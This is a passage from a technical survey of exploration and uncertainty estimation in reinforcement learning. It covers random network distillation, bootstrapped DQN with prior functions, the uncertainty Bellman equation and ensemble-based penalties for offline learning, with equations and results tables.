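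The quarter in the last step is a tuning choice. Burda and colleagues started with 32 copies of the game. When they moved to 128, they kept the amount of data used to train the predictor constant so that the bonus wouldn't vanish before the policy could learn from it. How quickly a state's bonus shrinks therefore depends on the training schedule as well as the agent's experience.

### Why a copy can be wrong

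Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error:

- **Too little data.** The predictor has trained on few similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty.
- **Randomness.** The quantity to predict is itself random, as when a network predicts the next screen of a game with chance events.
- **A misspecified model.** The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple to represent the right answer.
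- **Learning dynamics.** A good predictor exists, but the optimiser fails to find it.

RND is meant to remove prediction error caused by randomness and misspecification. The random target always gives the same output for the same input, and if the predictor has the same architecture, some setting of its weights copies the target exactly. Optimisation can still fail, so a state the agent has visited often can keep a high error if the target's output there is hard to fit.

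Burda and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to check that the error responds to the amount of data. They trained predictors on mixtures of zeros and one other digit, changing the proportions but not the total. The zeros stood for states the agent has seen many times and the other digit for rare ones. On new images of the other digit, the error fell steadily as the number of training examples of that digit rose.

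They also raise the objection to their own method that a predictor could copy the random target perfectly on every possible input, and then no input would look novel. Such a predictor exists, since the random target is one. They answer that ordinary gradient training didn't produce one in the MNIST test, but that test covers only one dataset and one pair of networks. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, ran into the problem on simulated robots, where the input is a short list of measurements instead of an image. When they made the predictor larger than the random target, it sometimes copied the target well on inputs outside the data.

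### Results in Atari games

In Montezuma's Revenge, agents that received only the bonus consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. They also scored points by picking up keys and opening doors to reach new rooms. With the game reward added, the best agent often found 22 rooms. One longer run visited all 24 and completed the level once.

The average final scores in six games with rare rewards, over three runs each, are less uniform:

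| Game | With RND | Without a bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |

RND made a large difference in three games and little or none in the others. An agent whose bonus came from errors in predicting the next observation scored only 400 in Montezuma's Revenge, because it sought out randomness. Scale also helped, and most of these runs used about 2 billion frames, roughly forty times as many as the pseudo-count agent that reached 15 rooms.

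The bonus did not produce long-range planning. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors and four keys, and each key opens one door. The final room lies behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by passing up two easier doors that would reward it immediately. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus gave the agent too little incentive to save keys, and the agent rarely did so.

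They also noticed that once an agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often began interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. They suspect that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. A caution penalty based on the same novelty estimate would keep an agent away from the skull only while the skull was rare in its experience. After a million jumps, the penalty would be gone even though the skull was just as deadly.

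### The error in infinitely wide networks

Burda and colleagues suggested a link between RND and ensembles, in which several networks train on the same problem and their disagreement is the novelty estimate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) adds a fixed random network to each ensemble member. If all the labels are zero, each member has to learn to cancel its own random network, which means copying it with the sign reversed. On this view, the RND error estimates the uncertainty in predicting a function that is zero everywhere.

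*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems that make the analogy precise in the infinite-width limit. In this limit, the weights move so little during training that the network's output is a linear function of them. A training step at input x′ then changes the output at x in proportion to a fixed number Θ(x,x′), given by the neural tangent kernel. The architecture determines this kernel, which acts as a measure of similarity between inputs.

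Let X be the set of training inputs and ε₀(x) the difference between predictor and random target before training. Once training is complete, the difference is

$$\varepsilon_\infty(x) = \varepsilon_0(x) - \Theta_{xX}\,\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\,\varepsilon_0(X).$$

Training removes the initial error at the training inputs and extends that correction to x according to how similar x is to those inputs. If x is itself a training input, the error at x is zero.

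The case of a single training input x₁ shows what this implies. The formula becomes ε₀(x) − kε₀(x₁), where k is Θ(x,x₁) divided by Θ(x₁,x₁). Suppose the output of an untrained network has variance 1 at every input, and its outputs at x and x₁ have correlation ρ. The initial error is the difference between two independent random networks, so its variance is 2, and after training the variance at x is

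$$2\,(1 + k^2 - 2k\rho).$$

For a similar input with k = 0.8 and ρ = 0.9, this gives 0.40. For a dissimilar one with k = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, it gives 1.94, almost the same as before training.

If a network f is trained on a real label y₁ at x₁, its output at x becomes f₀(x) − k(f₀(x₁) − y₁). The variance of this output across many random initialisations, called the ensemble variance, is 1 + k² − 2kρ, which is 0.20 and 0.97 for the same two inputs. This is exactly half the expected squared RND error, because RND compares two random functions and each ensemble member contains only one.

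In Corollary 3.2, Zanger and colleagues equate the expected squared RND error with the ensemble variance, but under the corollary's own assumptions the error is twice the variance. Their proof sketch divides by two, and Theorem 3.4 includes the one half, so the slip doesn't affect the rest of the argument. It also doesn't affect a ranking of states, or a bonus whose scale the designer tunes anyway. But someone who takes a threshold from an ensemble and applies it to the raw RND error will flag states at half the intended variance.

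Theorem 3.4 covers the version used in practice, in which the predictor and the random target each have K output heads on shared hidden layers. Half the mean squared error over the K heads has the same probability distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 separately trained networks. The ensemble needs one more network because its mean must be estimated, while the mean RND error is known to be zero. Both estimates are centered on the true variance, with a relative standard deviation of √(2/K), which is about 45 percent for 10 heads and 6 percent for 512. If the assumptions hold, one pair of networks can therefore replace a large ensemble.

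### A variance without labels

The label y₁ shifts the ensemble's average prediction but does not affect its variance. For any number of training points, in the infinite-width limit, both the ensemble variance and the expected RND error depend on the training inputs but not on the labels. They measure distance from the data, as defined by the kernel, and cannot show whether a prediction is wrong.

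RND's novelty estimates don't depend on rewards. If two agents have visited the same 10,000 states and trained the same pair of RND networks in the same way, their novelty estimates are identical everywhere. This holds even if one agent trained its value network on correct rewards and the other on rewards from a broken sensor, which makes the second agent's values useless. Similarly, if an agent expects a reward of 1 and receives −100, its novelty estimates change just as they would have if the reward had been 1.

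RND's error depends on which inputs the agent has seen and not on their values, which isn't necessarily a flaw. The uncertainty in Bayesian regression with a fixed kernel has the same property, and it is correct there because the kernel describes how quickly the unknown function can change. If the true values vary that smoothly, distance from the data indicates how far off the agent's predictions are likely to be. The kernel is an assumption about the unknown function, as the hypothesis class is for a KWIK learner, and in both cases the agent can trust a wrong prediction if the assumption is false. For a robot on a table, a position just inside the edge and one just beyond it are nearly the same input. If the data stop at the edge, RND rates the position beyond it as almost familiar, the value network predicts that it is almost as good, and the robot falls. New wallpaper can cause the opposite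 error, because it changes many pixels and may look novel to RND even though the values stay the same.

The kernel's measure of distance can also be odd. In some networks, a familiar input multiplied by a thousand still counts as perfectly familiar.

### A random target that gives a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible functions, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. For noise-free regression with a kernel K, the posterior variance at x is

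$$K_{xx} - K_{xX}K_{XX}^{-1}K_{Xx}.$$

Here one kernel describes both the prior and how information spreads from one input to another. The standard RND error involves two kernels, κ, which describes how untrained networks vary, and Θ, which describes how training generalises, so the result isn't a Bayesian posterior.

Zanger and colleagues make the two match by changing the random target, following earlier work on ensembles. The tangent kernel Θ is the sum of a part due to the last layer's weights and a part due to all earlier layers. The untrained predictor contributes the last-layer part, which equals κ, to the initial error, so the random target must contribute the earlier-layer part. To build this target, they take the gradient of the untrained predictor's output with respect to its weights, multiply each last-layer entry by zero and every other entry by an independent random number,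 and add up the results. The initial error then has kernel Θ, and after training its variance is the posterior variance above with K = Θ.

Each output head's error is now a random draw from the posterior, centred on zero. Adding that error to an estimate of the mean prediction gives a plausible alternative function, so K heads give up to K independent functions. The inference is exact, but the prior is still the one that the architecture implies, and the posterior variance still does not depend on the labels.

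Zanger and colleagues checked this numerically by training two-layer networks on 10 random points in three dimensions and evaluating the estimates at 5,000 test points. They compared an ensemble of 512 models with a single 512-head RND model, for both the standard and the Bayesian version, at several layer widths. The discrepancy shrank sharply as the networks became wider, and the trend was already visible at practical widths. The results confirm the algebra, but a learning agent's experience is very different from a fixed set of 10 points.

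### What the limit leaves out

Finite-width networks learn features, so their measure of similarity changes during training. In the infinite-width limit, it stays fixed. The limit also makes the output heads statistically independent, even though they share all their hidden layers. In a real network, heads that rely on the same learned features can be wrong together, and then K heads carry less information than K + 1 separate networks. Zanger and colleagues leave open how far the equivalence holds in such networks. They also assume training on a fixed dataset, all at once and in infinitely small steps, whereas an exploring agent keeps changing its data and trains on small batches.

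The equivalence theorems assume that training runs to completion. In that limit, the error is zero at every training input, whether the agent has been there once or a thousand times. So if RND distinguishes between one visit and a hundred to the same state, it does so because training is unfinished, which the theorems don't cover.

Unfinished training doesn't produce anything like a count either. Suppose each training step on a state removes 5 percent of the remaining error there. The squared error falls to 36 percent of its initial value after 10 steps and to about 0.004 percent after 100, whereas a bonus of 1/√N would be at 32 percent and 10 percent. The error's decline is of the kind that Kolter and Ng showed to be too fast for a PAC-MDP guarantee. Dividing all bonuses by their running standard deviation keeps them from vanishing together, but it doesn't correct the ratios between states.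 One would therefore expect the loose fit between RND bonuses and true counts in the grid world of Lobel and colleagues.

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, consider this imprecision RND's main weakness and call it "bonus inconsistency". Their variant distils a distribution of random networks, which adds an implicit pseudo-count. They report better results than standard RND on hard exploration problems, and also use the method as a penalty on fixed datasets.

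### A guarantee on the cautious side

In an earlier paper, *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020) prove that uncertainty estimates from copying random functions never fall below the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm, and that they go to zero as data accumulate. Any error relative to that algorithm is therefore an overestimate, which suits a cautious agent better than an underestimate. The central argument does not require infinitely wide networks.

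The RND error, averaged over random targets, can't be smaller than the posterior variance, whatever the predictor's architecture. The random target can be treated as an unknown function drawn from the prior. The predictor learns the function's values at the training inputs and must estimate the others. No estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the Bayesian posterior mean, whose expected squared error is the posterior variance. A single random target can still give a lower error by luck, which is a reason to use many outputs.

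This also clarifies the objection about the perfect copier. On average, a predictor can copy the random target outside the data only if the data already determine the target's outputs there. This is possible in principle, because the target has a finite number of weights and enough observations can determine all of them. A Bayesian would then be right to be certain about the target, and an RND error of zero would not underestimate the uncertainty about it. But the target is an arbitrary function, so the agent can't use this certainty to predict whether the floor ahead will hold.

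### RND as a penalty on fixed datasets

Rezaeifar and colleagues made the first attempt to use RND for caution in offline learning. They tested it on simulated robots with continuous actions and concluded that it couldn't separate state-action pairs in the dataset from others. They suggested that random networks capture meaningful features of images but may not do so for other inputs. Instead of RND, they used the error of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it.

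Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test with data from a simulated walking robot. They compared the penalty for recorded actions with the penalties for random actions and for recorded actions with added noise. RND clearly separated the recorded actions from the other two kinds, about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks did. The only difference they found in the published code of Rezaeifar and colleagues was that the predictor had two fewer layers than the random target. Such a predictor may be unable to reach zero error even on the training data, and Ciosek and colleagues had advised against it. But the settings used for the published results were not available, so the cause of the disagreement remains uncertain.

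Even with good separation, adding the penalty gave poor scores. With continuous actions, the agent can't compare every option, so another network, the actor, proposes an action and improves it by following the gradient of the value minus the penalty. Nikulin and colleagues suspected that the actor couldn't find low-penalty actions. To test this, they removed the value estimates and trained the actor only to reduce the penalty while keeping its actions varied. It should have learned to imitate the dataset. But when the random target received state and action joined in one list, as is usual, the penalty stayed far too high, and in some runs the actor could even move further from the recorded actions.

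The remedy was to change how the action enters the random target. In feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM), a network processes the action into a list of hidden features h, and the state s determines how to scale and shift each of them:

$$h \;\mapsto\; m(s)\odot h + c(s).$$

Of the arrangements tested, only FiLM let the actor reduce the penalty to its level on the data. A small example with four states and two-dimensional actions suggests why. With the joined list, the penalty's gradient was noisy and pointed towards the recorded actions only near them. With FiLM, the gradient was smooth and pointed towards those actions from everywhere.

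The finished method averaged 85.2 on a standard set of 18 robot datasets, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The best competing method without an ensemble averaged 73.6, and three ensemble methods averaged between 84.4 and 85.7, one of them using up to 500 value networks. On a harder set of maze tasks, the finished method averaged 76.6, below the best ensemble's 83.6. In one maze it scored 65.5, with a spread of 35.7 across four runs.

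These scores are better evidence for RND as a penalty than the separation test, because random and noisy actions are easy cases, whereas a trained actor tends to find any place where the penalty is mistakenly low. The scores also depend heavily on details outside the theory. With FiLM in the random target, changing only how the predictor combined state and action raised the average over six tasks from 67.3 to 99.9. Nikulin and colleagues picked the best version by running the trained agents in the simulator, which a designer with only a fixed dataset can't do.

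## Disagreement among value estimates

RND measures how unfamiliar an input is, regardless of what the agent needs to predict about it. A more direct approach is to train several value estimates on the same problem and use their disagreement as the novelty estimate. The estimates should agree where the data determine how much future reward an action brings, and can differ elsewhere.

### Following one estimate for a whole episode

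A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes a state and estimates the value of each action. Agents that use one often explore with a rule called ε-greedy, which picks the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. Random actions seldom produce a long sequence of correct choices. If a reward requires 20 correct choices between two actions, an agent choosing at random reaches it about once in a million attempts.

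Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, replaced the random steps with a random choice of value estimate. Their network has K output heads on shared lower layers, and each head estimates the value of every action. At the start of each episode, the program picks one head at random, and the agent takes that head's highest-valued action at every step. The program stores each transition (state, action, reward and next state) with a mask, a random string of K zeros and ones. Head k trains on the transition only if the kth entry of the mask is 1, so each head gets its own resample of the data. Each head's value target also uses that head's own estimate for the next state.

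Suppose nine of ten heads assign the highest value to a small reward nearby, while the tenth overestimates the value of an untried action at the far end of a corridor. In about one episode in ten, the agent acts on the tenth head's estimates and walks straight to the far end. It heads there from the first step because the tenth head's separate value targets carry its high estimate back through the corridor. If the agent finds nothing, training lowers the estimate, and the agent stops going there when it follows that head.

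Osband and colleagues tested Bootstrapped DQN on chains of N states in which the agent has to keep moving right to earn the best return. They cite a lower bound of 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes on the average time a method needs to learn the task if it doesn't plan its exploration over several steps. That is 1,123 episodes for 21 states and about a million for 31. Each run lasted only 2,000 episodes, yet the learning time of Bootstrapped DQN grew gradually with the length of the chain. Two variants used the same network but chose a new head at every step or took the action that most heads favoured. Neither could explore long chains, so the advantage depended on staying with one head.

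In a harder version, moving right worked only half the time. Bootstrapped DQN did about as well as a provably efficient sampling method that used the true table of states, and much better than UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with near-optimal bounds. For a problem this small, one of the best bounds of the time guaranteed only that there would be fewer than 10 billion clearly bad episodes.

On 49 Atari games, an agent with ten heads reached human scores about 30 percent faster on average than DQN. But its best score was higher than that of the DQN Osband and colleagues trained themselves in only 24 games, lower in 24, and tied in Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent reached the first key after 20 million frames, while DQN received no reward in 200 million. However, the agent didn't learn properly from the experience, and its best average score was 100.

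The Atari runs did not resample the data. Osband and colleagues gave every head all of it to save computation, because the fraction each head received had made little difference in preliminary tests. They say the heads still differed because each started from different random weights and trained towards its own value target. They add that Atari games are deterministic, so the outcomes contain no noise for resampling to reveal. The scores are therefore evidence for randomly initialised heads with separate targets, but they provide little evidence about the statistical bootstrap that gave the method its name.

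### What resampling leaves out

Resampling can only reuse outcomes that the agent has already observed. Suppose an agent has pulled a lever 20 times and received zero reward each time. Every resample consists of zeros, so the members of an ensemble that fits its data exactly all predict zero reward. But an outcome with probability 0.05 has a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of never appearing in 20 pulls. If that outcome gives a reward of 100, the expected reward is 5 per pull, yet the ensemble gives the agent no reason to try again. The ensemble would also give a cautious agent no reason to stop if the unseen reward were -100.

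If one of the 20 outcomes were non-zero, each member's resample of 20 draws would include it with probability 64 percent, so some members would expect a payoff and others would not. A Bayesian would be uncertain even if all 20 outcomes were zero. Starting from a uniform prior over the probability of a payoff, they would still give a 5 percent chance that it is above 0.13.

The same problem extends to inputs the agent has never seen. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and colleagues trained ensembles of small networks on 11 points along a line, all with value zero except the one at the right-hand end. Members that differed only in their random starting weights barely disagreed anywhere. Resampling the data made them disagree beyond the right-hand end, because some members' samples included the non-zero point and others didn't. Far to the left, where all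 the nearby data were zeros, the resampled members still agreed almost perfectly. In the infinite-width limit, random starting weights do keep members' predictions different away from the data, but the effect was negligible in these networks, which had two layers of 20 units.

### Adding a fixed random function

The repair in the 2018 paper is to give each member k a second network p_k, called a prior function, whose random weights never change. The member's value estimate is the sum

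$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + p_k(s,a),$$

and training adjusts only f_k. On the data, f_k learns to cancel whatever p_k adds, so the members can agree. Elsewhere nothing forces the cancellation to be exact, and the different prior functions keep the members apart even if every reward so far was zero. At a new state, some member is then likely to have a value high enough to attract the agent.

Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure is exact Bayesian inference in linear regression. Let each observation be y = θᵀx plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and let the prior for the weights θ be Gaussian with variance λ in every direction. Each member adds fresh noise of variance σ² to the labels, which gives ỹ, and draws random weights θ̃ from the prior. It then computes

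$$\tilde\theta + \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(\tilde y_i - (\tilde\theta+\theta)^\top x_i\bigr)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The result is a random draw from the true posterior. A large ensemble of such members therefore has the posterior's mean and spread.

The proof depends on the noise in the labels and on the last term, which penalises large changes. For a single unknown number with σ² = λ = 1 and 20 observed zeros, the procedure gives a standard deviation of 1/√21, or 0.22, across members, as Bayes' rule requires. If the members resample the labels instead of adding noise, the labels remain zero and the standard deviation drops to 1/21, or 0.05. Without the penalty as well, it is zero. The deep version resamples, giving each member a random half of the transitions, and its loss has no such penalty. The prior functions therefore restore disagreement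 about untried actions and unvisited states, but a network that fits its data exactly is as overconfident as before about the lever that the agent has already pulled 20 times.

The main experiment used an N by N grid in which the agent drops one row per step and moves left or right. The button for "right" varies from cell to cell. Each move to the right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and only an agent that moves right every time receives the reward of 1, so one policy in 2^N succeeds and a learner that avoids the penalties never finds the reward. With 20 members, only the ensemble with prior functions solved the large grids, up to N = 60. Its learning time grew roughly as N³, which is 216,000 for N = 60, while 2^60 is about 10^18. An agent with a bonus of β/√N(s) did much worse, even though it had the true visit counts N(s).

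In a second task, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart, with a small penalty for moving and a reward only when the pole was upright and centred. Only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive score. The designer has to choose how large to make these functions. When they were too small, the agent learned to stay still, but larger ones took longer to unlearn.

The linear theory did not predict which version would work. In an alternative version, there is no separate prior function, and the penalty pulls each member's weights towards its own random draw. Both versions produce exact posterior samples in the linear case, but the alternative hardly helped in the grid experiment with neural networks.

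Prior functions can also disturb learning. Training the sum Q_k towards its value target is equivalent to training f_k on the altered reward r + γp_k(s′,a′) − p_k(s,a), where the two added terms are unrelated to the real reward. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that these terms act as high-variance noise, which spreads from state to state through the value targets and destabilises the value estimates. It proposes learning the uncertainty with a separate loss to avoid this.

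### The guarantee for tables

Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions is a deep relative of randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), which fits a linear value function to noisy versions of the data and follows one such function per episode. Osband and colleagues cite a bound on its expected regret when the linear features amount to a table. With |S| states, |A| actions and T time steps, the regret grows no faster than

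$$\sqrt{|S|\,|A|\,T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For 100 states and 4 actions, and with those factors ignored, this is 2,000 after 10,000 steps and 20,000 after a million, so the average loss per step falls from 0.2 to 0.02. A separate result for problems with a single state shows that a fixed ensemble, trained as the data arrive, can do about as well as drawing a completely new sample each episode. The number of members it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions.

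No bound of this kind covers the deep versions. Osband and colleagues present the theory as a check that the method is sensible in simple settings, and explicitly not as a guarantee for more complex ones. A neural network's features change as it learns, and the deep agent replaces Gaussian noise with resampling. Even where the bound holds, it limits only the total reward lost and, like PAC-MDP, does not guarantee that any single prediction is accurate.

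### Familiar states with uncertain values

A state can be novel even if its value is certain, or familiar even if its value is uncertain. For example, an agent may know its front door perfectly but not know what lies beyond the garden gate. The door is a familiar state, but even there, the value of a policy that goes through the gate is uncertain.

Conversely, an agent may be able to work out the value of a state it has never visited. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Osband and colleagues point out that roughly d well-chosen measurements determine the weights, and therefore the reward everywhere, whereas an agent that relies on counts has to cover the whole space. Covering the space to within a distance ε of every point takes on the order of 1/ε^d measurements. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10 billion measurements instead of about ten.

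O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, showed how uncertainty about later states adds to uncertainty about earlier ones. The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its expected reward plus the expected value of what follows. Their version does the same with variances:

$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \sum_{s',a'} P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a'|s')\,u(s',a').$$

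Here ν is the local uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the reward and transition probabilities at (s,a) itself. P is the agent's current average estimate of the transition probabilities, and π is the policy being evaluated. With a discount factor γ, the second term is multiplied by γ², because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ².

In a simple example, an agent moves from a lobby to a corridor and then to a room, after which the episode ends. The transitions are known and there is no discount. The rewards are unknown, and the estimate of each has a variance of 1/n after n visits. Most earlier episodes ended before the agent reached the room, which it has entered once.

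| State | Visits | Local uncertainty ν | Value uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 100 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| Corridor | 25 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Room | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a policy always goes on from the lobby to the room, its value in the lobby is about as uncertain as its value in the room, even though the lobby is a hundred times as familiar. The uncertainty in the lobby is only 0.01 for a policy that stops there.

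O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that u is never below the true posterior variance of the value, assuming that the policy is fixed, that mean rewards lie in a known range, and that no state can recur within an episode. The last condition is mild in theory, since the same place at different times can be treated as different states. But u may be well above the true variance. If the agent moves from the lobby to the corridor only half the time, and otherwise the episode ends with no further reward, the equation gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 1.04 = 0.53 for the lobby, while the true variance is 0.01 + 0.25 × 1.04 = 0.27.

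Unknown transitions loosen the bound much more. In the tabular case, the proven upper bound on ν is (σ² + Q²_max|S|)/n, where σ² is the variance of the reward, Q_max is the largest possible total reward, and |S| is the number of possible next states. For episodes of 100 steps with rewards of at most 1 and two possible next states, the transition term, Q²_max|S|/n, is 20,000/n. An agent that used this bound as its value of ν would need 20,000 visits to bring ν down to about 1.

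Ordinary count bonuses also overestimate uncertainty because they add standard deviations, when only variances add for independent errors. In the example, a bonus of 1/√n at each state totals 0.1 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.3 along the path, while the true standard deviation is √1.05, or 1.02. If a fixed amount of uncertainty is spread evenly over H states, the summed bonus is √H times too large, and the agent has to try the long path H times as often before its bonus drops to that of an equally uncertain single step. In a test with H = 10, an agent with count bonuses took far longer than one using the uncertainty equation to find that a single step was the better choice. This error probably also contributed to the poor performance of exact counts in the grid of Osband and colleagues.

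To apply the equation to Atari, O'Donoghue and colleagues treated the last layer of a DQN as a linear model. They estimated ν from how well past data covered the current features, and trained a second output to estimate u. They describe this version as heuristic because states recur, the policy keeps changing, ν is only approximate, and the equation is never solved exactly. Over 57 games, the median score was 79 percent of the human score for DQN, 95 percent for the agent that used the equation, and 77 percent for an agent with a bonus built from the same local uncertainty. Passing the uncertainty back over 150 steps at a time raised the median to 126 percent. The gap between 77 and 95 percent is good evidence that propagating variances helps, because those two agents measured novelty in the same way.

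### Value uncertainty from a single pair of networks

An ensemble multiplies the cost of training. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, adapted the idea behind RND so that one pair of networks can estimate value uncertainty. As in RND, a fixed random target g assigns a number to every state and action, and a learner u tries to reproduce it. But u never trains on g directly. It learns from an artificial reward,

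$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a'),$$

where a′ is the action that the policy under study would take next. If this were the real reward, g would be the correct value function, because g(s,a) equals the reward plus γ times the next value. The learner can therefore recover g wherever the data show what happens under the policy, all the way to the end. The squared difference between u and g is the novelty estimate.

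In one example, the data contain a chain of states in which the agent always took action a. The policy under study takes the untried action b in the third state. The difference between u and g for b, written e, stays at its initial value because no data correct it. It carries back to the second state as γe and to the first as γ²e. With γ = 0.7, the squared errors in the second and first states are 49 and 24 percent of e². RND, fully trained on the same transitions, would have zero error in both states, since the agent has visited them many times.

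In the infinite-width limit, half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of separately trained value functions. Zanger and colleagues later proved the corresponding equivalence for ordinary RND. The theorem concerns value functions for a given policy, so it does not apply to Bootstrapped DQN, where each head follows its own best actions, which change during training. For a given policy, the variance again depends on where the data lie and not on the rewards in them.

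The artificial reward is also the negative of the term that disturbs training with prior functions. For a given policy and a model whose solution is linear in the rewards, each ensemble member equals the value estimate for the real reward plus the difference between its prior function and the learner's copy of that function. Estimating this difference separately keeps its randomness out of the value estimate.

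*Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) obtains an ensemble's variance without any random target. In the infinite-width limit, with suitable priors, the ensemble's variance at an input x is the Bayesian posterior variance for the tangent kernel Θ. This equals the similarity of x to itself, Θ(x,x), minus a reduction due to the training data. The reduction is what a network would predict at x if each training point's label were its similarity to x. For example, with a single training point, self-similarities of 1 and a similarity of 0.8 between that point and x, the label is 0.8, the prediction at x is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

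Each such regression would work for only one query x, so the method trains a single network that takes the query as a second input and must generalise to new queries. This generalisation is approximate and can miss novelty, because any overestimate of the subtracted term lowers the estimated variance by the same amount. The derivation covers ordinary regression, so the result measures uncertainty about a prediction at x, not about long-run value. As an exploration signal in the 3D game environment VizDoom, where rewards were rare, the method was competitive with ensembles.

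### Turning the spread into a penalty

A cautious agent can use the same ensemble by acting on a low estimate, such as the minimum over the members or the mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Suppose five members value one action at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and another at 7.4, 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 and 7.6. The first action has both the higher mean (10 versus 7.5) and the higher minimum (8 versus 7.4). But the mean minus two standard deviations is 7.2 for the first action and 7.4 for the second, so an agent using this rule would choose the second.

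Taking the minimum also implicitly subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean, and that multiple grows with the number of members. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected minimum lies 0.56 standard deviations below the mean for two members, 1.5 for ten, and 3.0 for 500. Making the estimate more cautious in this way soon requires many more networks, which helps to explain why one of the offline methods in the comparison by Nikulin and colleagues used up to 500 value networks. Neither rule lowers the estimate where all members agree on the same wrong value.

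The penalty has to enter the value target at the next action, for the reasons given by Rezaeifar and colleagues. If the target uses the minimum across members, they all train towards the same number, which tends to erase the disagreement the penalty depends on. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) measured a variance of about 10^−7 between heads with shared targets. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed prior network to preserve uncertainty where data are sparse, so that predictions there can be conservative.

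An agent that has learned a model of its environment can get several value estimates without training an ensemble. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, simulate 0, 1, 2 or more steps with the model, then apply the value function to the predicted state. These estimates should agree if the model and the value function are both correct. The agent ranks states by their mean estimate plus β times the standard deviation of the estimates, with a positive β for exploration and a negative one for caution. In a grid world where the training data left out one corner, the disagreement extended further from that corner as the simulations became longer.

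Zanger and colleagues tested ensembles on a fixed dataset by letting the agent refuse tasks. Each task was to walk to a door of a given colour in a small grid world. The policy that produced the data was expert at most tasks but failed systematically at some, such as reaching doors in the north wall. Nearly all combinations of task and layout appeared in the data, so the novelty of the starting state could not identify the tasks where the policy failed. Before each task, the agent rejected a fixed number of colours, those with the most uncertain values, and then received one of the others.

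| How the agent rejected tasks | Score, smallest grid | Score, largest grid |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| RND with an added prior | 10.41 | 5.64 |
| Ensemble with prior functions, 3 members | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble with prior functions, 35 members | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| One pair of networks (value uncertainty) | 10.54 | 6.72 |

The large ensemble scored roughly twice as high as random rejection, and the single pair of networks matched the ensemble with less computation. Plain RND scored lower than random rejection. These scores come from the best policy in each training run, which the experimenters found by testing the policies in the grid world. The agent also knew in advance how many tasks to reject, so it only had to rank the tasks by uncertainty and didn't have to set a threshold for rejecting them.

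## Approximate Bayesian inference over network weights

An ensemble represents uncertainty with a few networks that fit the data. Bayesian inference would use every possible network, each weighted by how well it explains the data and how plausible it was beforehand. If w stands for all the weights of a value network and D for the data, Bayes' rule turns the prior p(w) into the posterior

$$p(w|D) = \frac{p(D|w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D|w')\,p(w')\,dw'}.$$

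Running the network with different weights drawn from the posterior gives a range of value estimates for each state and action. The range is wide where networks that fit the data equally well disagree, and it narrows as data accumulate. An agent can explore by drawing one set of weights and acting on the resulting values, which is called Thompson sampling. Bootstrapped DQN approximates this by following one head per episode. A cautious agent can instead act on values near the bottom of the range.

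The posterior is easy to calculate for a single unknown weight. Suppose each observation equals the weight plus noise of variance 1, and the prior is very broad. After n observations, the posterior standard deviation is 1/√n, which is about 0.32 for 10 observations and 0.01 for 10,000.

The integral in the denominator is hard to compute for neural networks because it runs over all the weights at once. A network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of 20 units has 481 weights. Trying 10 values for each would mean evaluating 10^481 networks, and deep reinforcement learning often uses millions of weights. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* notes that the resulting predictions have no closed form in deep learning, so every method is an approximation. It therefore sees no point in classifying methods as Bayesian or non-Bayesian, and considers it useful only to ask how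 close each comes to exact Bayesian predictions.

### Dropout at prediction time

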